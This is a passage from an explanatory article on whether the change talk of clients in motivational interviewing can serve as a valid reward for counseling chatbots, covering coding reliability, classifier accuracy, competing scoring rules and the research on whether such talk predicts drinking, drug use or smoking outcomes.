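Two other features of the scheme matter for a reward. Amrhein and colleagues left out bare assent, such as "yeah." If a chatbot asks, "So you'll throw the pack out tonight?" and the smoker types "yeah," the chatbot has worded the promise. They also divided each session into tenths to track how strength rose or fell and to look separately at how the session ended. A single average for the whole session would not show that a client began by refusing to change and ended with a plan.

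### How far human coders agree

Two people who label the same statements will agree on some of them by luck. Researchers therefore usually report kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two coders agree on 80% of statements and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

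In Ali, coders agreed more after training and when there were fewer categories. Four engineering students with no background in MI labeled five of the smokers' conversations, met with MI clinicians to settle their disagreements, and then labeled five more. Their kappa rose from 0.66 to 0.74 for change talk, sustain talk and neutral talk, and from 0.47 to 0.60 for all 17 codes. People can therefore agree fairly well on whether a smoker is talking for or against quitting. They agree less well on whether "I'm ready to try" is a commitment, a leaning or something else, and a reward based on commitment alone depends on that distinction.

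### Counts and proportions

The simplest score is the number of change-talk statements, C. Longer conversations tend to have higher counts, so sessions of different lengths are hard to compare. For the professional counselors' count, *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* compared sessions of about 20 minutes with AnnoMI sessions averaging 23 minutes, using only the longer AnnoMI sessions to keep the lengths similar. A chatbot trained on the count could raise its score just by keeping people talking.

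The usual alternative is the proportion of change talk in all change and sustain talk:

P = C / (C + S)

S is the number of sustain-talk statements. Neutral talk isn't counted, which makes a large difference because there is so much of it. In the conversations with the first of two MIBot versions that Ali analyzed, 36% of the smokers' utterances were change talk, 13% were sustain talk and 51% were neutral. Leaving out the neutral utterances raises the share of change talk from 36% to nearly three-quarters.

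Measures of change talk can diverge widely, as Yokotani's study of gamblers shows. The study compared 267 members who had gone at least three years without gambling, according to the group's records, with 1,625 who had not. The abstinent members had posted an average of 410 change-talk statements, compared with 116 for the others. They had also posted more sustain talk (99 statements compared with 38) because they had written almost four times as much overall. Their average proportion of change talk was only modestly higher, at 74% compared with 68%. The average probability that the classifier gave to change talk, across everything a member wrote, was almost the same in the two groups (0.298 and 0.299).

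The gap between the groups was therefore large, small or nonexistent, depending on the measure. Fourteen members had no proportion because they posted neither change talk nor sustain talk. Although researchers can leave such people out of a comparison, a developer has to decide what reward a chatbot gets for a conversation like theirs.

Ali also scores the direction of a conversation. Statements of commitment, activation and taking steps count as +2 if they favor change and -2 if they favor smoking. Statements of desire, ability, reasons and need count as +1 or -1, and everything else counts as 0. The conversation's "motivation slope" is the slope of a straight line fitted through these scores, and it is positive if the smoker's talk moves toward change. The slope reflects the order of statements but not the strength of a commitment, since "I swear I'm done" and "I guess I'll cut down a bit"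 both score +2.

### How well programs label client talk

Training would need a program to do the labeling, since people can't code thousands of conversations as they happen. For each class, recall is the share of the real cases that the program finds, and precision is the share of the program's labels that are right. The F1 score combines the two, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

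Ali tested AutoMISC on 241 client utterances from the ten conversations the students had labeled. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, it correctly labeled 88% of them as change, sustain or neutral talk, with a macro F1 of 0.87. With Gemma-3-12b, a much smaller model that ran on a laptop, the macro F1 was 0.80. On all 17 codes, GPT-4.1 got 76% right, but its macro F1 fell to 0.41 because it did well on the common codes and badly on many of the rare ones.

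Ali also compared the program's labels with the human labels in AnnoMI. The program labels utterances and AnnoMI labels whole turns, so Ali gave each turn the label the program had used most often within it and counted ties as change talk. Agreement was 77%, with a kappa of 0.51. The table gives the results for each class, treating the human labels as correct.

| Class | Smokers' chats: recall | Smokers' chats: precision | AnnoMI: recall | AnnoMI: precision |
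|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change talk | 71 of 73 (97%) | 71 of 84 (85%) | 703 of 963 (73%) | 703 of 1,177 (60%) |
| Sustain talk | 33 of 43 (77%) | 33 of 39 (85%) | 234 of 355 (66%) | 234 of 545 (43%) |
| Neutral talk | 107 of 125 (86%) | 107 of 118 (91%) | 2,766 of 3,499 (79%) | 2,766 of 3,095 (89%) |

The results on the smokers' chats may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers refined the program's instructions on the same ten conversations. However, the problems Ali describes fixing concerned the counselor's talk. On AnnoMI, some apparent errors come from matching two different coding systems, and the rule for ties increases the number of turns labeled as change talk.

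Even so, the errors don't simply cancel out. The program overcounted change talk in both collections, finding 84 statements instead of 73 in the smokers' chats and 1,177 turns instead of 963 in AnnoMI. In the smokers' chats, this raised the proportion of change talk from 63% to 68%, mainly because the program missed sustain talk and labeled neutral remarks as change talk. In AnnoMI, the proportion fell from 73% to 68% because the program also labeled 275 neutral turns as sustain talk. Since the proportion was too high in one collection and too low in the other, a developer could not correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount.

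Accuracy was much lower in a test on recorded speech. *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction* (Han, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) used five real counseling sessions with college students about their drinking. Qwen3-Omni, a model that can process audio directly, labeled each utterance 12 times, three times under each of four sets of instructions, and its most common label became the final one. That label was right 52.6% of the time, with a macro F1 of 46.4%. Always answering "neutral" would have been right 44% of the time.

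Several differences could explain the gap between this result and Ali's. Han and colleagues used a smaller model and spontaneous speech, and they gave the model each utterance without the surrounding conversation. Newer models may do better than either program. But developers can't assume a classifier that works on smokers' typed messages will also work on students' speech about alcohol.

Yokotani's classifier, which predates the use of large language models for this work, has the highest published score here, but that score is also the least informative. Its average precision and recall were 0.94 across six classes, but three of those classes were kinds of counselor talk, which might be easy to tell from client talk. Half of the labeled examples came from coding manuals, with each sentence rewritten in up to 51 versions by swapping in different kinds of gambling and different Japanese pronouns.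 Splitting such a collection at random puts near-copies of the same sentence in both the training and test sets, so the classifier could score well by recognizing sentences it had already learned.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CALM-IT*, used GPT-5 to label change and sustain talk in simulated counseling. They describe its accuracy on AnnoMI as high but give no figure. They also compared ratings by a smaller version, GPT-5-mini, with those of licensed psychologists on how well counselors encouraged change talk and softened sustain talk. The weighted kappas, which count near misses as partial agreement, were 0.54 and 0.52, indicating moderate agreement. This comparison concerns the counselor's skill, so it doesn't test the labels on client talk.

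### Where the labels go wrong

Commitment language, the obvious candidate for a reward, is rare. Only six of the 241 client utterances in Ali's test were commitments to change. The program labeled three of them correctly and the other three as activation or taking steps. Those mistakes would affect a reward for commitment alone, but not a count of change talk or Ali's slope, which gives all three kinds the same score. The test included no commitments to keep smoking, so it didn't test whether the program would recognize one.

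Mistakes in the other direction are more worrying for a reward. The program labeled 18 utterances as activation toward change, but human coders agreed with only four of those labels. The coders had called five of the others neutral and put six in the leftover category of change talk. Those 11 should have scored 0 on Ali's scale, but the program's labels gave them +2 each.

Other errors come from missing context. "Definitely" can be a promise to quit or a refusal, depending on the question. In Ali's test, the program's accuracy on the three main classes rose from 83% with only the utterance to 88% with three earlier turns and 90% with five. Adding more turns did not raise accuracy further, and extra context did not improve the macro F1 for the 17 codes.

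How a remark is coded also depends on the purpose of the conversation. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a student says that drinking during the week "really messes with my classes the next day." The model tended to label such remarks neutral, while human coders often counted them as change talk because they gave a reason to drink less. The model also made the opposite mistake, labeling neutral remarks as change talk. Coders would normally call "I guess things were better for me back in my freshman year" neutral because it expresses no wish to change, even though it sounds like regret.

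A speaker's tone can also change the meaning. Han and colleagues give the example of a client who says "I suppose I could try" in a flat, hesitant voice. In their test, macro F1 was 43.5% with transcripts alone and 50.2% with transcripts and audio, though the transcript-only version also used one fewer set of instructions. When a smoker types to a chatbot, there is no voice to analyze. "Sure, I'll quit tomorrow, same as last Monday" is worded like a promise, and a program has to recognize the sarcasm from the text.

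None of these programs rates commitment strength on Amrhein's scale from -5 to +5. A developer who wanted to use it as a reward would have to build a rater and test the rater separately, because a model that accurately tells change talk from sustain talk may not be able to tell a +4 from a +1.

### Two conversations, four scores

Suppose the labels are perfect. Two invented smokers, Dana and Marek, each have a short conversation with the chatbot. The table lists what they say about smoking, in order, with invented strength ratings for their commitments.

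| Smoker | Statement | Label | Commitment strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | "This cough is getting worse." | Change talk (reason) | |
| Dana | "It's costing me a fortune." | Change talk (reason) | |
| Dana | "My kids hate the smell." | Change talk (reason) | |
| Dana | "I do love the first one in the morning." | Sustain talk (desire) | |
| Dana | "And it calms me down at work." | Sustain talk (reason) | |
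| Dana | "I'm not smoking in the car anymore." | Change talk (commitment) | +4 |
| Dana | "I guess I'll cut down a bit." | Change talk (commitment) | +1 |
| Marek | "I'm not quitting this year." | Sustain talk (commitment) | -3 |
| Marek | "My dad did die of lung cancer, though." | Change talk (reason) | |
| Marek | "If I quit, I might see my girls grow up." | Change talk (reason) | |
| Marek | "Okay, I'll throw the pack out tonight." | Change talk (commitment) | +4 |

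Four scoring rules give these results:

| Rule | Dana | Marek | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of change-talk statements | 5 | 3 | Dana |
| Proportion of change talk | 5/7 = 71% | 3/4 = 75% | Marek |
| Mean commitment strength | (4 + 1)/2 = +2.5 | (-3 + 4)/2 = +0.5 | Dana |
| Strength of the last commitment | +1 | +4 | Marek |

The winner changes from row to row, even though the words and labels stay the same. A single labeling error can also reverse a result. If a program labeled "And it calms me down at work" as neutral, Dana's proportion would rise to 5/6 (83%), above Marek's. In Ali's test, the program made this kind of mistake with nine of 43 sustain-talk statements.

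Ali suggests that labels like these could supply reward signals for automated counselors. But turning labels into a reward requires a scoring rule, and different rules favor different replies. Under the count, each additional reason to quit always adds one point, which rewards a counselor for continuing to ask for reasons. Galland and colleagues used a similar reward for client statements but added a penalty, giving 5 points for change talk and -5 for sustain talk. On that part of their reward, Dana's conversation would score 15 points and Marek's 10.

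Scoring by proportion makes it more important to avoid sustain talk. One more reason to quit would raise Dana's proportion from 5/7 to 6/8, a gain of less than 4 percentage points. One fewer remark in favor of smoking would raise it to 5/6, a gain of 12 points. If a smoker has said nothing in favor of smoking, the proportion is already 100% and more change talk can't raise it. A chatbot trained on this score would be rewarded for steering people away from what they like about cigarettes, even when they need to talk about it.

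Mean strength penalizes weak promises. Dana's score would be +4 if she had never offered to cut down, so the chatbot would have scored higher by ending the conversation before she made the offer. Scoring only the last commitment would remove that penalty if a stronger promise followed, and would make Marek's initial refusal irrelevant. Scoring the slope would make his refusal an advantage, because his talk would rise from a lower starting point. A smoker who made the same promise to quit in every message would have a slope of zero.

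## Whether commitment language predicts later behavior

Scoring only the last commitment, one of the rules that put Marek ahead of Dana, comes closest to what Amrhein and colleagues found in 2003. Their study made commitment language the leading candidate predictor of behavior change. Later researchers have mostly counted statements instead of rating their strength, and have found much weaker links between what clients say and what they later do.

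### The 2003 study of drug users

Each of the 84 drug users had one videotaped session, as part of a trial in which MI brought no overall benefit. The researchers followed them for a year, checked their reports with urine tests, and calculated the proportion of days each client stayed off drugs. The clients fell into three groups. "Maintainers" were mostly abstinent before the session and remained so. "Changers" had been using often and became mostly abstinent. "Stragglers" had also been using often, and improved only partly or not at all.

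These groups differed in the strength of clients' commitments but not in the number of statements clients made. The difference was clearest in the last tenth of the session, when clients were responding to a plan for change. Clients who expressed stronger desire, ability, need and reasons also tended to make stronger commitments, but commitment strength better predicted abstinence.

Amrhein and colleagues then tested how well commitment strength could sort clients into those who did well and those who did poorly. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of clients:

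| Prediction from commitment strength | Did poorly | Did well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will do poorly | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Will do well | 8 | 56 | 64 |
| Total | 23 | 61 | 84 |

Predictions from commitment strength were right for 71 clients (84.5%), while predicting that everyone would do well would have been right for 61 (72.6%). If a developer had counted the 64 promising sessions as successes, 56 (88%) would have been correct.

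The formula would probably do worse with new clients, because the researchers fitted it to the same 84 people whose outcomes it then classified. It could have picked up chance patterns in that sample along with real ones. A more cautious test is how much commitment strength adds to a prediction based on drug use at intake, which a counselor already knows. In each of two tenths of the session, commitment strength explained about an additional 5% of the variation in later abstinence. That is a respectable amount for a few minutes of talk, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

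Nine clients reported abstinence that their urine tests contradicted. Although they gave false answers on a checklist, their commitment strength in the session had been similar to that of the stragglers. Firm commitment may therefore be harder to fake in speech than on a checklist, at least when nobody is trying to draw out firmer speech. Nine people are too few to settle the matter, but they also show why urine tests are useful. A client who tells a counselor what the counselor wants to hear may do the same with the researcher who calls six months later. Without tests, the two answers would agree, and the client's talk would seem to have predicted the outcome.

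### Later studies

By contrast, Baer and colleagues found no relationship between commitment language and how much 54 homeless adolescents later used alcohol or drugs, as Gaume, McCambridge and colleagues (2014) report in *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*. The adolescents were using alcohol or drugs and were not seeking treatment. The best predictor was a kind of sustain talk: statements about not wanting to change, or not being able to. These came up only about once every eight minutes, but the adolescents who made more of them were less often abstinent one and three months later. Those who gave more reasons for changing cut down more in the first month.

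Other researchers reached more favorable conclusions. Moyers and colleagues reported in 2007 and 2009 that people in treatment for drinking problems who said more in favor of change later drank less. Vader and colleagues found the same among heavy-drinking college students, but only in one of two groups, where the counselor gave students a personalized report on their drinking.

Such results are hard to compare because researchers adjust for different things, and some publish only the significant relationships. For *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018) therefore asked the original researchers for their data. They found 36 studies with 3,025 participants and obtained data for 34 of the studies. For each, they calculated the unadjusted correlation between client talk and later behavior.

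A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. In the table, a positive number means that clients with more of that talk later drank or used more. Rewarding change talk would be valid only if the correlations in the first column were clearly negative.

| Clients | Number of clients | Amount of change talk | Amount of sustain talk | Proportion of change talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
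| People treated for drinking (Moyers) | 118 | +0.04 | +0.10 | −0.09 |
| Homeless adolescents (Baer) | 51 | −0.03 | +0.19 | not available |
| Students sent to counseling by their college (Apodaca) | 92 | −0.01 | +0.28 | −0.29 |
| Emergency patients (Gaume) | 97 | −0.07 | +0.15 | −0.01 |
| Young Swiss men, earlier study (Gaume) | 149 | −0.04 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Young Swiss men, later study (Gaume) | 208 | +0.23 | +0.29 | +0.03 |
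| Students given a report on their drinking (Vader) | 30 | −0.42 | +0.21 | −0.70 |
| Students given no report (Vader) | 30 | +0.21 | +0.34 | −0.11 |
| All available studies combined | | about 0 | +0.19 | −0.16 |

The amount of change talk had no detectable relationship to later behavior. In the 24 samples for which Magill and colleagues had this correlation, more change talk went with better outcomes in 14 and worse outcomes in ten. The combined estimate was close to zero, with a margin of error of 0.06 either way, which is precise enough to have shown a sizable effect. In the largest sample in the table, the 208 young men, those who talked more about changing drank more afterward, possibly because heavy drinkers have more to say about cutting down.

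Sustain talk was far more consistent. More of it was associated with worse outcomes in 22 of the 24 samples. The same association was the main finding of Apodaca and colleagues' 2014 study of students whose college had required them to attend (third row of the table).

The proportion of change talk also predicted outcomes, but no better than sustain talk (the client's arguments against change) alone, so there is little sign that adding change talk improves the prediction. Most of the predictive information may come from sustain talk, so the fact that the proportion predicts drinking does not show developers that promises and reasons to change are worth rewarding.

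Penalizing sustain talk would also cause problems. Magill and colleagues regard sustain talk as a normal product of exploring mixed feelings, and they warn that avoiding it would bring back the kind of counseling that MI was meant to replace.

Other reviews agree on the main pattern. An earlier meta-analysis by Magill and colleagues (2014, 12 studies) also found that sustain talk predicted worse outcomes and that the balance between change talk and sustain talk predicted outcomes, but that change talk alone did not. Pace and colleagues (2017, 19 studies) found the same contrast between change talk and sustain talk. The 2016 review *Understanding the process of motivational interviewing* was more favorable to change talk, but it relied on what researchers had chosen to report.

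The pattern also appeared outside the United States and Europe. In a trial of counseling for harmful drinking in Goa, India, *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* found that patients who argued less against change had better drinking outcomes, but those who spoke more in favor of change did not.

Change talk may predict behavior only for some clients or with some counselors. Gaume, Magill and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Under what conditions*, using 174 sessions between counselors and 20-year-old Swiss men who drank heavily but had not sought help. They averaged the strength of each man's change talk over the session, adjusted for how much he drank at the start and measured his drinking three months later. The Goa researchers say Gaume and colleagues' work suggests that change talk matters when counselors are more experienced and alcohol problems are more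 severe. Counselor experience and problem severity were both limited in Goa, which could explain why change talk predicted nothing there.

Magill and colleagues compared clients who had sought treatment with clients who hadn't. The proportion of change talk predicted outcomes about equally well in both groups. But only a handful of samples consisted of people seeking treatment, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

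Researchers have also tested whether the counselor's manner predicts later behavior better than the client's words do. In the same meta-analysis, observers' ratings of counselors' empathy had a correlation of −0.04 with later behavior, too small to distinguish from zero. But almost all the counselors were trained, supervised and rated as good, and ratings that vary so little can't predict much. The result therefore gives little support to a system such as DACT, which rewards the coach's conduct, but it isn't strong evidence against it either.

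### What a correlation of 0.16 means for 100 people

Suppose 100 clients are divided into the 50 with the higher proportions of change talk and the 50 with the lower. If change talk were unrelated to drinking, about 25 from each half would be among the 50 who later drank least. With a correlation of 0.16, and if both measures follow a bell curve, about 28 would come from the higher half and 22 from the lower. Sustain talk, with a correlation of 0.19, gives almost the same split.

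The calculation uses the formula

share = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the size of the correlation. For 0.16, the result is 0.551. It is also the chance that, of two clients picked at random, the one with the higher proportion of change talk will do better. A developer who used the proportion to decide which of two clients' conversations had gone better would therefore be right about 55 times in 100 and wrong about 45 times. Tossing a coin would be right 50 times.

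Small correlations can still be useful. A clinic with thousands of patients might use one to decide whom to call first, because doing slightly better than chance helps when the only consequence of a wrong guess is an unnecessary phone call. But training a chatbot repeatedly selects whatever scores highest, and correlations from ordinary sessions mostly describe clients with middling scores. They provide little evidence about conversations with unusually high ones.

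The small correlation also explains why individual studies disagree so much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.16, a study needs about 300 clients. The studies that Magill and colleagues collected averaged 75 clients, and half had 53 or fewer. Among the 30 students in Vader's study who got a report on their drinking, the correlation with change talk was −0.42, but the data are compatible with anything from about −0.07 to −0.68.

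None of the studies behind these averages followed smokers to see whether they quit. Most were about drinking or other drug use, and a few were about gambling, diet or medication. The smoker's chatbot would therefore rely on the assumption that talk predicts smoking about as well as it predicts drinking.

### Do promises predict better than other statements?

Counting all change talk together could hide which kinds of statement predict behavior. "My kids hate the smell" and "I'll throw the pack out tonight" each add one to the total, but perhaps only the promise predicts anything. Magill, Bernstein and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, using data from 13 studies and 1,556 people, most of them young drinkers who were not seeking treatment. They examined seven kinds of statement, including commitments, reasons and taking steps. For each kind,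 they correlated later addictive behavior with the number of statements for change, the number against change and the proportion for change.

How often clients committed to changing, or to not changing, did not predict how they did on any of the three measures. The same was true of statements about taking steps. This is the opposite of what one would expect if talk became more informative as it got closer to action.

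Clients' reasons predicted outcomes better than their promises did. Clients who gave more reasons for keeping the habit had worse outcomes (a correlation of 0.155), and those whose reasons leaned toward change had slightly better ones (−0.089). Statements against change also predicted worse outcomes when they were about desire or ability, or when they fell into a leftover category that included hypothetical and impersonal remarks.

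Oddly, clients who made more remarks in favor of change in the leftover category had slightly worse outcomes. In an example from the coding manual, which Magill and colleagues cite, a client says that a month on a desert island would make quitting possible. This sounds like change talk, but it describes circumstances the client doesn't have. But the correlation was only 0.074, and leaving out any one of several studies made it nonsignificant. About one of the 21 correlations tested would reach significance by chance even if client talk didn't predict outcomes.

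Commitment language may have failed to predict behavior in these studies for several reasons. Commitments against change, such as "I won't stop smoking weed," are rare, so a real effect might have gone undetected. Promises to change may include what Miller and Rollnick, cited by Magill and colleagues, call "dubious change talk," in which clients say what they think the counselor wants to hear or express a wish more than an intention. Sustain talk is less open to this distortion, because a client gains little approval by telling a counselor how much they enjoy drinking.

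These results do not refute the 2003 study by Amrhein and colleagues, which was not among the 13. Magill and colleagues counted statements, and the 2003 study also found that counts did not separate the groups. The 13 studies counted statements over the whole session, while Amrhein and colleagues found the clearest differences near the end.

Some later evidence does favor strength. In one of Gaume and colleagues' studies of young Swiss men, the association between the average strength of the men's talk and how much they drank six months later fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). In a 2016 study, again of young men who were not seeking treatment, the strength of change talk predicted improvements in drinking, but its frequency did not. Strength therefore has the best evidence of prediction, but it is also the hardest version of the score to measure consistently. Magill and colleagues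 note that few researchers rate it, partly because coders often disagree about it.

There is therefore almost no evidence for rewarding the smoker's chatbot by the number of promises the smoker makes. There is some evidence for rewarding it when the smoker makes firm commitments late in a conversation, but it comes from a few studies of people talking to human counselors.

### A test with electronic pill caps

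Most of these studies measured drinking or drug use largely by asking people about it. In *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV*, Hogan, Catley and colleagues (2020) instead used electronic bottle caps to record each time their 62 participants in Kansas City opened their HIV medication. They counted a dose as on time if the participant opened the bottle within two hours of the scheduled time.

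The researchers coded a counseling session about motivation to take the medication. Participants made a median of 38 statements in favor of taking it as prescribed (change talk) and 13 against (sustain talk). Neither the amount of each kind of talk nor the proportion of change talk predicted who improved from the week before the session to the week after.

On average, participants took 76% of their doses on time in the week before the session and 74% in the week after, so there was little improvement to predict. With a sample of 62, the study also had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a correlation of 0.16, the size found in the meta-analysis. It therefore can't rule out a link that weak, although it would probably have detected a strong one.

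Hogan and colleagues also point out that motivation is only one factor in whether people take their medication. Someone can fully intend to take every dose and still forget, or be away from home when one is due. Similarly, a smoker who says "I'll throw the pack out tonight" may be sincerely and accurately reporting an intention, and still buy another pack on the way to work.

### Typed and machine-led conversations

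People might be more honest with a program because they have less reason to please it, or they might make promises more casually because nobody will remember. Either would change how well a statement predicts behavior. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language*, a randomized trial with cannabis users, is suited to investigating this because it applies Amrhein's coding, including its strength ratings, and follows participants' later cannabis use. A statement such as "I swear I will never use marijuana" gets the same kind of rating in computer and face-to-face interviews, so researchers can compare how firmly people commit and what they do afterward.

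Smokers who tried MIBot were more confident a week later that they could quit. But confidence, like change talk, is something people report about their own future, and a smoker can become more confident without smoking less. To validate change talk as a reward for MIBot, researchers would need to show that smokers who spoke more, or more firmly, in favor of quitting were more likely to quit.

The gamblers' typed posts that Yokotani analyzed do come with a record of abstinence, but some of the change talk describes abstinence that has already begun, such as "I can save money because I stopped gambling." If abstinent members post more remarks like this, their words may result from abstinence rather than predict it. A study of prediction has to score words written before the behavior.

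### Motivation that clients bring with them

A client's talk might predict change even if the counselor influenced neither. In Psychwire's *Change Talk and Sustain Talk*, Miller says that the balance of a client's arguments predicts change, then raises an objection: "Motivated clients get better, and unmotivated clients don't." On this view, the talk reflects motivation the client already had on arrival.

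Prior motivation alone could produce the correlations in the meta-analyses. Suppose 100 smokers talk to a chatbot, and half are already motivated to quit. The motivated smokers are more likely to promise to quit and more likely to quit, but within each group, making the promise doesn't change a smoker's chance of quitting.

| Smokers | Number who promise | Quit among those who promise | Quit among those who don't |
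|---|---|---|---|
| 50 motivated | 30 | 12 of 30 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 50 unmotivated | 10 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All 100 | 40 | 13 of 40 (33%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |

In the bottom row, smokers who promise to quit seem considerably more likely to do so. The correlation between promising and quitting is 0.14, close to the 0.16 that Magill and colleagues found for the proportion of change talk. But persuading ten more unmotivated smokers to promise, as a chatbot might, would not cause any of them to quit.

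The link between sustain talk and later drinking could come partly from people who drink heavily and enjoy it, since they will probably say so in the session and go on drinking heavily afterward. The meta-analyses can't rule this out, because they use plain correlations that don't adjust for differences between people at the start. Magill and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Rodriguez and colleagues that fits this explanation. Clients who later used more drugs or alcohol had voiced more sustain talk early in the session, before the counselor had much time to influence them.

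Failing to adjust for people's starting points can also hide a real link. If the heaviest drinkers talk most about cutting down, their change talk will correlate with more drinking later, even if it helped them drink less than they otherwise would have. The near-zero correlation for change talk might come from a helpful effect and this difference between people offsetting each other. Separating them requires measuring both drinking and motivation before the session.

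Some studies account for where people started. In the 2003 study, commitment strength predicted abstinence even after accounting for drug use at intake. But two people who use drugs equally often may differ in how much they want to stop, so accounting for drug use doesn't fully account for motivation.

Bertholet and colleagues studied how patients' talk shifted during a session, using the 97 emergency patients from one of Gaume's studies. They applied a hidden Markov model, which infers a speaker's underlying state from a series of statements. Patients who ended the session in a "toward change" state later had better drinking outcomes, whatever kind of talk they had begun with. This is harder to explain by motivation that was fully visible at the start, but some patients may have arrived close to a decision and needed only a few minutes to express it, whoever they were talking to.

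Direct questions about motivation often fail to predict behavior, though one might expect them to if talk simply revealed motivation. Gaume and colleagues describe a study of 172 young adults in an emergency department in which those who reported more readiness to change after counseling did not have better drinking outcomes. Either readiness to change matters less than people assume, or questionnaires measure it poorly. If questionnaires measure it poorly, adjusting for a questionnaire score would leave much of the clients' original motivation unaccounted for.

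The same difficulty affects a larger study by Lee and colleagues, who followed 333 injured patients with hazardous drinking. Each patient had completed a plan for changing their drinking during counseling, and the researchers rated its quality from 0 to 3. Better plans predicted better outcomes a year later, even after adjusting for patients' readiness before the session. Patients with both high readiness and a good plan did best relative to expectations. But the study included only people who had completed a plan, and counselors usually reach that stage only when a session has gone well. The counselors also wrote down the plans, working with the patients, so a good plan may reflect the counselor's skill as much as the patient's intention.

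## How a counselor's replies shape the words that are counted

Counselors influence both the plans they help clients write and which of the clients' thoughts come up at all. A scoring program can count only what the clients say.

### One sentence, several replies

Suppose the smoker tells the chatbot, "I love smoking, but the cough scares me." A reply such as "The cough has you worried" invites change talk, while "Smoking is a real pleasure for you" invites sustain talk. The smoker is equally honest and has the same mixed feelings in both cases, but the reply about the cough leads to a higher score.

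The chatbot could also respond to both halves by saying, "You love it, and at the same time the cough frightens you." MI counselors call this a double-sided reflection. The commentary *Interpersonal style should be included in taxonomies of behavior change techniques* recommends it for less motivated clients because it shows them that the counselor has heard their reasons on both sides.

Trainers can test whether counselors notice which kind of talk a reply favors. *Measuring a motivational interviewing practice orientation in criminal justice practitioners* describes a questionnaire in which a man wants to stay sober but can only afford to live with a brother who drinks. One reply begins, "Part of you really wants to stay clean." Another is that if he relapses, "it will definitely be because of your brother's negative influence." Both draw on what the man said, but the researchers classify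 the first as favoring change talk and the second as favoring sustain talk.

*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation* (Dobber, Snaterse and colleagues, 2021) describes a recorded session that includes both kinds of reply. The patient had stopped smoking after a heart attack but still took an occasional puff. Her coach went through her reasons for quitting, then said, "Apparently smoking did something for you." She agreed, and described cigarettes as a pal who had helped her with stress. Later the coach explained what nicotine does to blood vessels and emphasized that the decision was hers. She replied, "It has been a friend in my mind, but not for my body."

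A reward for change talk would have penalized the coach's remark about what smoking did for the patient, because sustain talk came next. But that remark brought out the idea of the cigarette as a friend, which she then reconsidered.

### Counting which statements follow which

To measure this influence, researchers use sequential analysis, which means counting how often one kind of utterance directly follows another. They code every statement by the counselor and the client, pair each counselor statement with the client statement that comes next, and calculate a transition probability. For change talk after a reflection about quitting, it is

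p = (number of these reflections that change talk directly follows) / (number of these reflections)

The researchers then compare p with the rate they would expect if the client's next statement did not depend on what the counselor had just said.

Dobber and colleagues studied 109 telephone sessions with 24 Dutch patients who had coronary artery disease. Coders noted whether each of the coach's questions and reflections pointed toward quitting, toward smoking, both ways or neither. Change talk followed 76% of the reflections and 66% of the questions that pointed toward quitting. Sustain talk followed 58% of the reflections and 58% of the questions that pointed toward smoking.

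The published percentages imply that change talk followed about 31% of the coaches' statements and sustain talk followed about 12%. Questions and reflections toward quitting made up only 23% of the coaches' statements, but they came directly before more than half of the change talk that followed a coach's statement.

The same approach has given similar results with very different clients. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* (Dobber, Latour and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 66 sessions with 14 patients who had schizophrenia and had relapsed after not taking their medication as prescribed. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* (Gosens, de Jonge and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 35 sessions with four clients in treatment for alcohol or cannabis use. In the table, the first number in each cell is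 the percentage of counselor statements directly followed by change talk, and the second is the percentage directly followed by sustain talk. For the patients with schizophrenia, "change" means taking the medication.

| Counselor's statement | Smokers with heart disease | Patients with schizophrenia | Clients with mild intellectual disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection toward change | 76 / 5 | 74 / 2 | 37 / 2 |
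| Question toward change | 66 / 5 | 69 / 4 | 52 / 5 |
| Two-sided question | 52 / 21 | 36 / 19 | 31 / 16 |
| Two-sided reflection | 43 / 21 | 29 / 24 | too few to analyze |
| Reflection against change | 16 / 58 | 5 / 67 | 7 / 31 |
| Question against change | 12 / 58 | 8 / 58 | 15 / 46 |
| Neutral question | 8 / 3 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 3 |
| Affirming, supporting and similar remarks | 19 / 3 | 6 / 4 | 11 / 3 |
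| Confronting, directing, warning and similar remarks | 37 / 7 | 7 / 4 | 8 / 6 |

In all three groups, clients mostly continued in the direction of the counselor's prompt. Two-sided prompts drew more change talk than sustain talk, but the imbalance was smaller than after prompts toward change. The link between prompt and reply was weaker for the clients with mild intellectual disability, who often answered reflections neutrally. Even so, Gosens and colleagues found that change talk followed 186 of the questions toward change, compared with about 37 expected by chance.

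Affirmations and expressions of support are central to MI, but clients mostly responded to them with neutral talk. Among the smokers, change talk followed confrontations, orders and warnings about twice as often as it followed affirming remarks. The 37% rate after confrontations was not significantly different from chance, and the other two studies did not replicate it, so it is weak evidence that pressure produces change talk. But if pressure does produce it, a reward that counts change talk would not penalize pressure. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* points out that pressure, including guilt, can produce change talk. Coders would give "I need to stop" a high rating whether the smoker wanted to quit or felt pressured.

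### Words supplied by the counselor

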